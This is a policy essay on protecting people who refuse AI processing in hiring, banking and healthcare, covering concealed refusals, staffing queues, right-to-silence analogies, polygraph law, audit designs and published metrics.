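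PSG's process would make this harder, because recruiters who conducted an interview also judged it. A second recruiter would have to decide from the transcript, after someone had removed the interviewer's name and the AI's self-introduction. Some clues would remain, since applicants spoke somewhat differently to the AI. When a model makes the prediction, PUC training addresses the related problem of the missing AI score.

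People also choose more honestly when their choice is hidden. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US remote workers to sort images with AI recommendations. Their chance of a longer contract depended on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did the task worse. These workers avoided AI to make a good impression, and an applicant might accept it for the same reason, so a visible choice partly reflects what people think the employer wants.

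### Sending some people to a human at random

If some randomly chosen accepters also get a human interview, having one is a less reliable sign that an applicant refused. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, 43% of refusers were weak, compared with 20% of all applicants. The table shows how the share of weak applicants among those interviewed by a human falls as more accepters get a human interview.

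| Accepters sent to a human | Human interviews per 1,000 applicants | Share of those applicants who are weak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 43% |
| 10% | 226 | 33% |
| 25% | 355 | 27% |
| 50% | 570 | 23% |

Sending a quarter of accepters to a human removes about 70% of the excess suspicion. Jabarian and Henkel roughly estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage market and $6.37 in a high-wage one, compared with $1.30 for the cheapest AI interview. For every 1,000 applicants, the 215 extra human interviews would add about $250 to $1,100 to the total cost.

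Unlike assigning every interviewer at random, this measure still lets people refuse the AI. The burden falls on people who accepted the AI because they wanted its convenience, so the employer should warn them that they may not get it. The measure doesn't work if the file still records who refused the AI.

### Keeping enough trained staff

As more people accept the AI, managers will want to cut the staff who serve everyone else. The effect on waiting times is easy to underestimate. In the standard model of a call centre:

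average wait = chance of having to wait × average length of a call ÷ spare staff

The number of spare staff is the total number of staff minus the average number who are busy. Suppose 54 people an hour refuse a bank's AI and ask for a human, and each call lasts ten minutes on average. Those calls add up to nine hours of work every hour, so nine staff are busy on average.

| Refusers per hour | Staff | Average wait |
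|---|---|---|
| 54 | 20 | Less than a second |
| 54 | 12 | 53 seconds |
| 54 | 10 | 6.7 minutes |
| 57 | 10 | 16.5 minutes |
| 59 | 10 | 56 minutes |

Halving the staff from 20 to 10 creates a wait of nearly seven minutes, even though ten people can handle all the calls. Five more callers an hour then push the wait to almost an hour, because spare capacity falls from one person to a sixth of a person. If one of the ten is off sick, the queue keeps growing even at 54 callers an hour. In practice some callers hang up, which the model leaves out. This shortens the queue but leaves those callers without help.

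The bank needs 13 staff to answer 95% of these calls within three minutes, which is roughly what Spain's law requires. They would be on the phone 69% of the time and could review the AI's decisions between calls, so the idle time need not be wasted.

Staff also need training and practice. Spain's law requires training both for the people who deal with customers and for those who design and manage the automated systems. Sending some people who accept AI processing to a human interviewer also helps interviewers keep their skills, because they might do too few interviews if they met only people who refuse.

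### Rules against drawing conclusions

Some refusals are impossible to hide. A jury sees that the defendant hasn't testified, so US law limits what jurors may infer from it. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the Supreme Court held that they may not treat this silence as evidence of guilt, though courts in England and Israel generally may.

Seidmann and Stein (2000) argue in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* that a right to silence also protects innocent people who speak. They are replying to Jeremy Bentham's classic objection that only the guilty benefit from the right, because an innocent person wants to explain herself. Suppose a guilty suspect and an innocent one each have a story that no witness can confirm. If silence counts as guilt, the guilty suspect has to lie, and her story may sound just like the innocent one's. Jurors know this, so they believe both less. If silence is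 safe, many guilty suspects prefer it to a lie that the police might expose, so the stories jurors hear are more often true.

Employers could benefit in the same way. If refusing an AI interview ruined an applicant's chances, those who expected to do badly might take it anyway and read out answers written by another AI. Good answers from honest applicants would then count for less. This argument doesn't apply to facts that people can't fake, such as the result of a supervised blood test.

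Scholars disagree about whether the theory fits real suspects. Bibas, a law professor and former prosecutor, objects that the theory predicts silence, while 80% to 90% of suspects talk to the police. *The Effects of a Right to Silence* (Seidmann, 2005) formalizes the theory and reports that the best data are inconsistent with competing models but not with its own. *An economic theory of the Fifth Amendment* (Mialon, 2005) uses a different model and finds that the right to silence can improve welfare only if juries are unduly biased against defendants. Recruiters who, without any figures, assume the worst about people who refuse AI processing would be similarly biased.

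People also have to believe that a rule of this kind will be followed. *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (2005) models a trial in which the right changes how often defendants stay silent only if they are completely confident that the court will respect it. Otherwise, guilty defendants still claim to be innocent. Seidmann and Stein think jurors obey *Griffin*, because otherwise hardly any defendant would decline to testify. This evidence is indirect, since it shows at most what defendants and their lawyers expect. An employer is in a better position than a court because it can often hide the refusal instead of relying on obedience.

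### When to ban the question

GPO's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1988) forbids most private employers in the US to "require, request, suggest, or cause" an employee or applicant to take a lie detector test, and separately forbids them to punish anyone who refuses. This means people don't have to rely only on their own refusal to avoid a test.

The Act also bans using or accepting test results, so applicants who have passed a test elsewhere can't start the unravelling by volunteering the result. A ban on waiving these rights matters for the same reason. The outline in United States Code's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* lists one, along with civil penalties and private lawsuits.

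Banning the request is better than protecting the right to refuse it when the person asking will inevitably know who refused, or has so much power that few people would dare to refuse. Serco Leisure's staff were in that position when the company wanted to scan their faces. The choice also depends on how much people gain from the processing, because a ban takes it away from those who want it. Banning lie detector tests took away something few honest job applicants wanted. But 78% of PSG's applicants chose the AI interview when given the choice, and a ban would have overridden them in order to protect a minority whom the employer could have protected in other ways.

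By this reasoning, a protected right to refuse is appropriate for job interviews, customer service and most medical uses. Employers should be banned from even asking employees to accept software that reads their emotions during meetings, because their manager would see who had refused and the employees have little to gain from agreeing.

### Testing for a penalty

Comparing the success rates of refusers and accepters can miss a penalty, because different kinds of people refuse and accept. Suppose refusers are slightly better candidates, as the test scores at PSG suggested, so that 35% of them would get an offer if recruiters treated them fairly, compared with 30% of accepters. If suspicion lowers the refusers' rate by five percentage points, both groups end up at 30% and the comparison doesn't reveal the penalty.

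A better test uses files that differ only in the refusal. The auditor prepares realistic applications and adds to a random half a note that the applicant asked for a human interviewer. Recruiters who don't know the purpose of the test then decide whom to invite, and no recruiter sees the same file twice. Because the auditor assigned the notes at random, any gap in invitation rates too large to be chance must come from the note.

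The number of files needed in each group is about:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the note. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist.

| Fall in success rate | Files needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | 290 |
| 30% to 25% | 1,250 |
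| 30% to 28% | 8,100 |

The files should go to many recruiters. If only five people judged all 2,500, one unusually suspicious recruiter could produce the whole gap.

A small test that finds no significant gap doesn't show that refusing carries no penalty. With 100 files in each group, an employer would miss a fall from 30% to 25% nearly nine times in ten. In their study of job seekers, Wang and colleagues set five percentage points as the largest change they would call negligible before looking at the data. They then concluded that a change was negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval lay within that limit. If there is really no penalty, an employer would need about 1,440 files in each group to have an 80% chance of passing such a test. With a limit of two points, it would need about 9,000 in each group.

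Someone still has to choose the limit, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is a matter of judgement. If 30% of refusers would normally succeed, a five-point fall is hardly negligible to them, because it means that one in six of those who should have succeeded doesn't.

Tests on files can't detect a curt interviewer or a lost booking. For that, the employer has to randomise what happens to real applicants. It could let half of them choose an interviewer and give the other half the AI, but this has several drawbacks:

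- If 22% of the first group asked for a human and lost five points by it, the group's overall success rate would fall by only 1.1 points. Detecting that takes about 27,000 applicants in each group.
- Applicants in the second group who wanted a human would not get one.
- The test compares refusing with accepting, but the baseline for a penalty is what would have happened without the AI.

In a better design, a separate office asks all applicants which interviewer they would prefer, then randomly assigns them to two groups. Applicants in the first group get the interviewer they prefer, and everyone in the second gets a human, as they would have before the AI was introduced, so nobody has to talk to an AI against their will. The auditor compares only the people in each group who asked for a human. They are similar people with similar interviews, but only those in the first group went through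 the process as refusers. If 22% ask for a human, about 5,700 applicants in each group are enough to detect a fall from 30% to 25%.

The auditor should count everyone the employer invited. Some people leave as soon as they learn that an AI is involved, as happened in the experiment in *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, and an audit that starts with completed interviews would miss them.

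### What to publish

Outsiders need four figures, all of which can mislead if an institution reports them carelessly.

| Figure | What to report | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Refusals and dropouts as shares of everyone offered the AI | A low rate may mean that people didn't know they could refuse |
| Waiting time | Median and slowest 5% for both routes, plus the share who gave up | An average may leave out people who gave up |
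| Outcomes | Success rates for both routes and the results of randomised tests | A raw gap may reflect who refuses |
| Complaints | Number about refusal and share upheld | People who don't know about a penalty can't complain |

Spanish companies covered by the law must have an accredited auditor check their service measurements every year. They must also prove that they complied, which helps customers because they can rarely see what happened inside the company. A similar rule for hiring would spare a rejected applicant from having to prove what a recruiter was thinking.

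When few people refuse, publishing their outcomes could identify them. A clinic where three patients refused AI processing last year could combine several years' figures or report jointly with other clinics.

### Fraud, small organisations and expensive alternatives

Some institutions can't offer all this. The lie-detector law has exemptions for government employers, security firms, investigations of drug theft and, within limits, other ongoing investigations. Exemptions for AI processing could be similarly specific. A bank might have to screen every payment for fraud, but that doesn't justify making a mortgage applicant talk to a chatbot. Where the processing is compulsory, the bank should say so rather than offer a refusal and then treat it as suspicious. Fraud investigators may have good reason to see who has avoided a check, but the staff who handle ordinary requests don't.

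Small organisations have trouble with both secrecy and staffing. In a practice with two doctors, the doctor who hears the refusal is often the one who treats the patient, so she can only avoid asking for reasons and give the same care. Staffing is easier to fix because organisations can share it. If ten small clinics each received a tenth of the bank's calls, each would need three people to answer 95% of them within three minutes, or 30 in all, while a shared service would need 13. Spain's law largely exempts smaller firms, since outside basic services such as energy, transport and post it covers only companies that have at least 250 workers or exceed certain financial limits.

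Cost is a weaker excuse in some fields than in others. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that human and AI job interviews differ in cost by no more than about $5 per interview, and that the human is cheaper in a low-wage market with an expensive AI. But replacing an AI that watches a hospital patient all night could take a nurse at every bed. The hospital can reasonably offer a refuser the regular checks that patients had before it bought the system, and tell her what she is giving up. If it wants to provide less than that on grounds of cost, it should publish what each option costs per patient so that others can check the claim.
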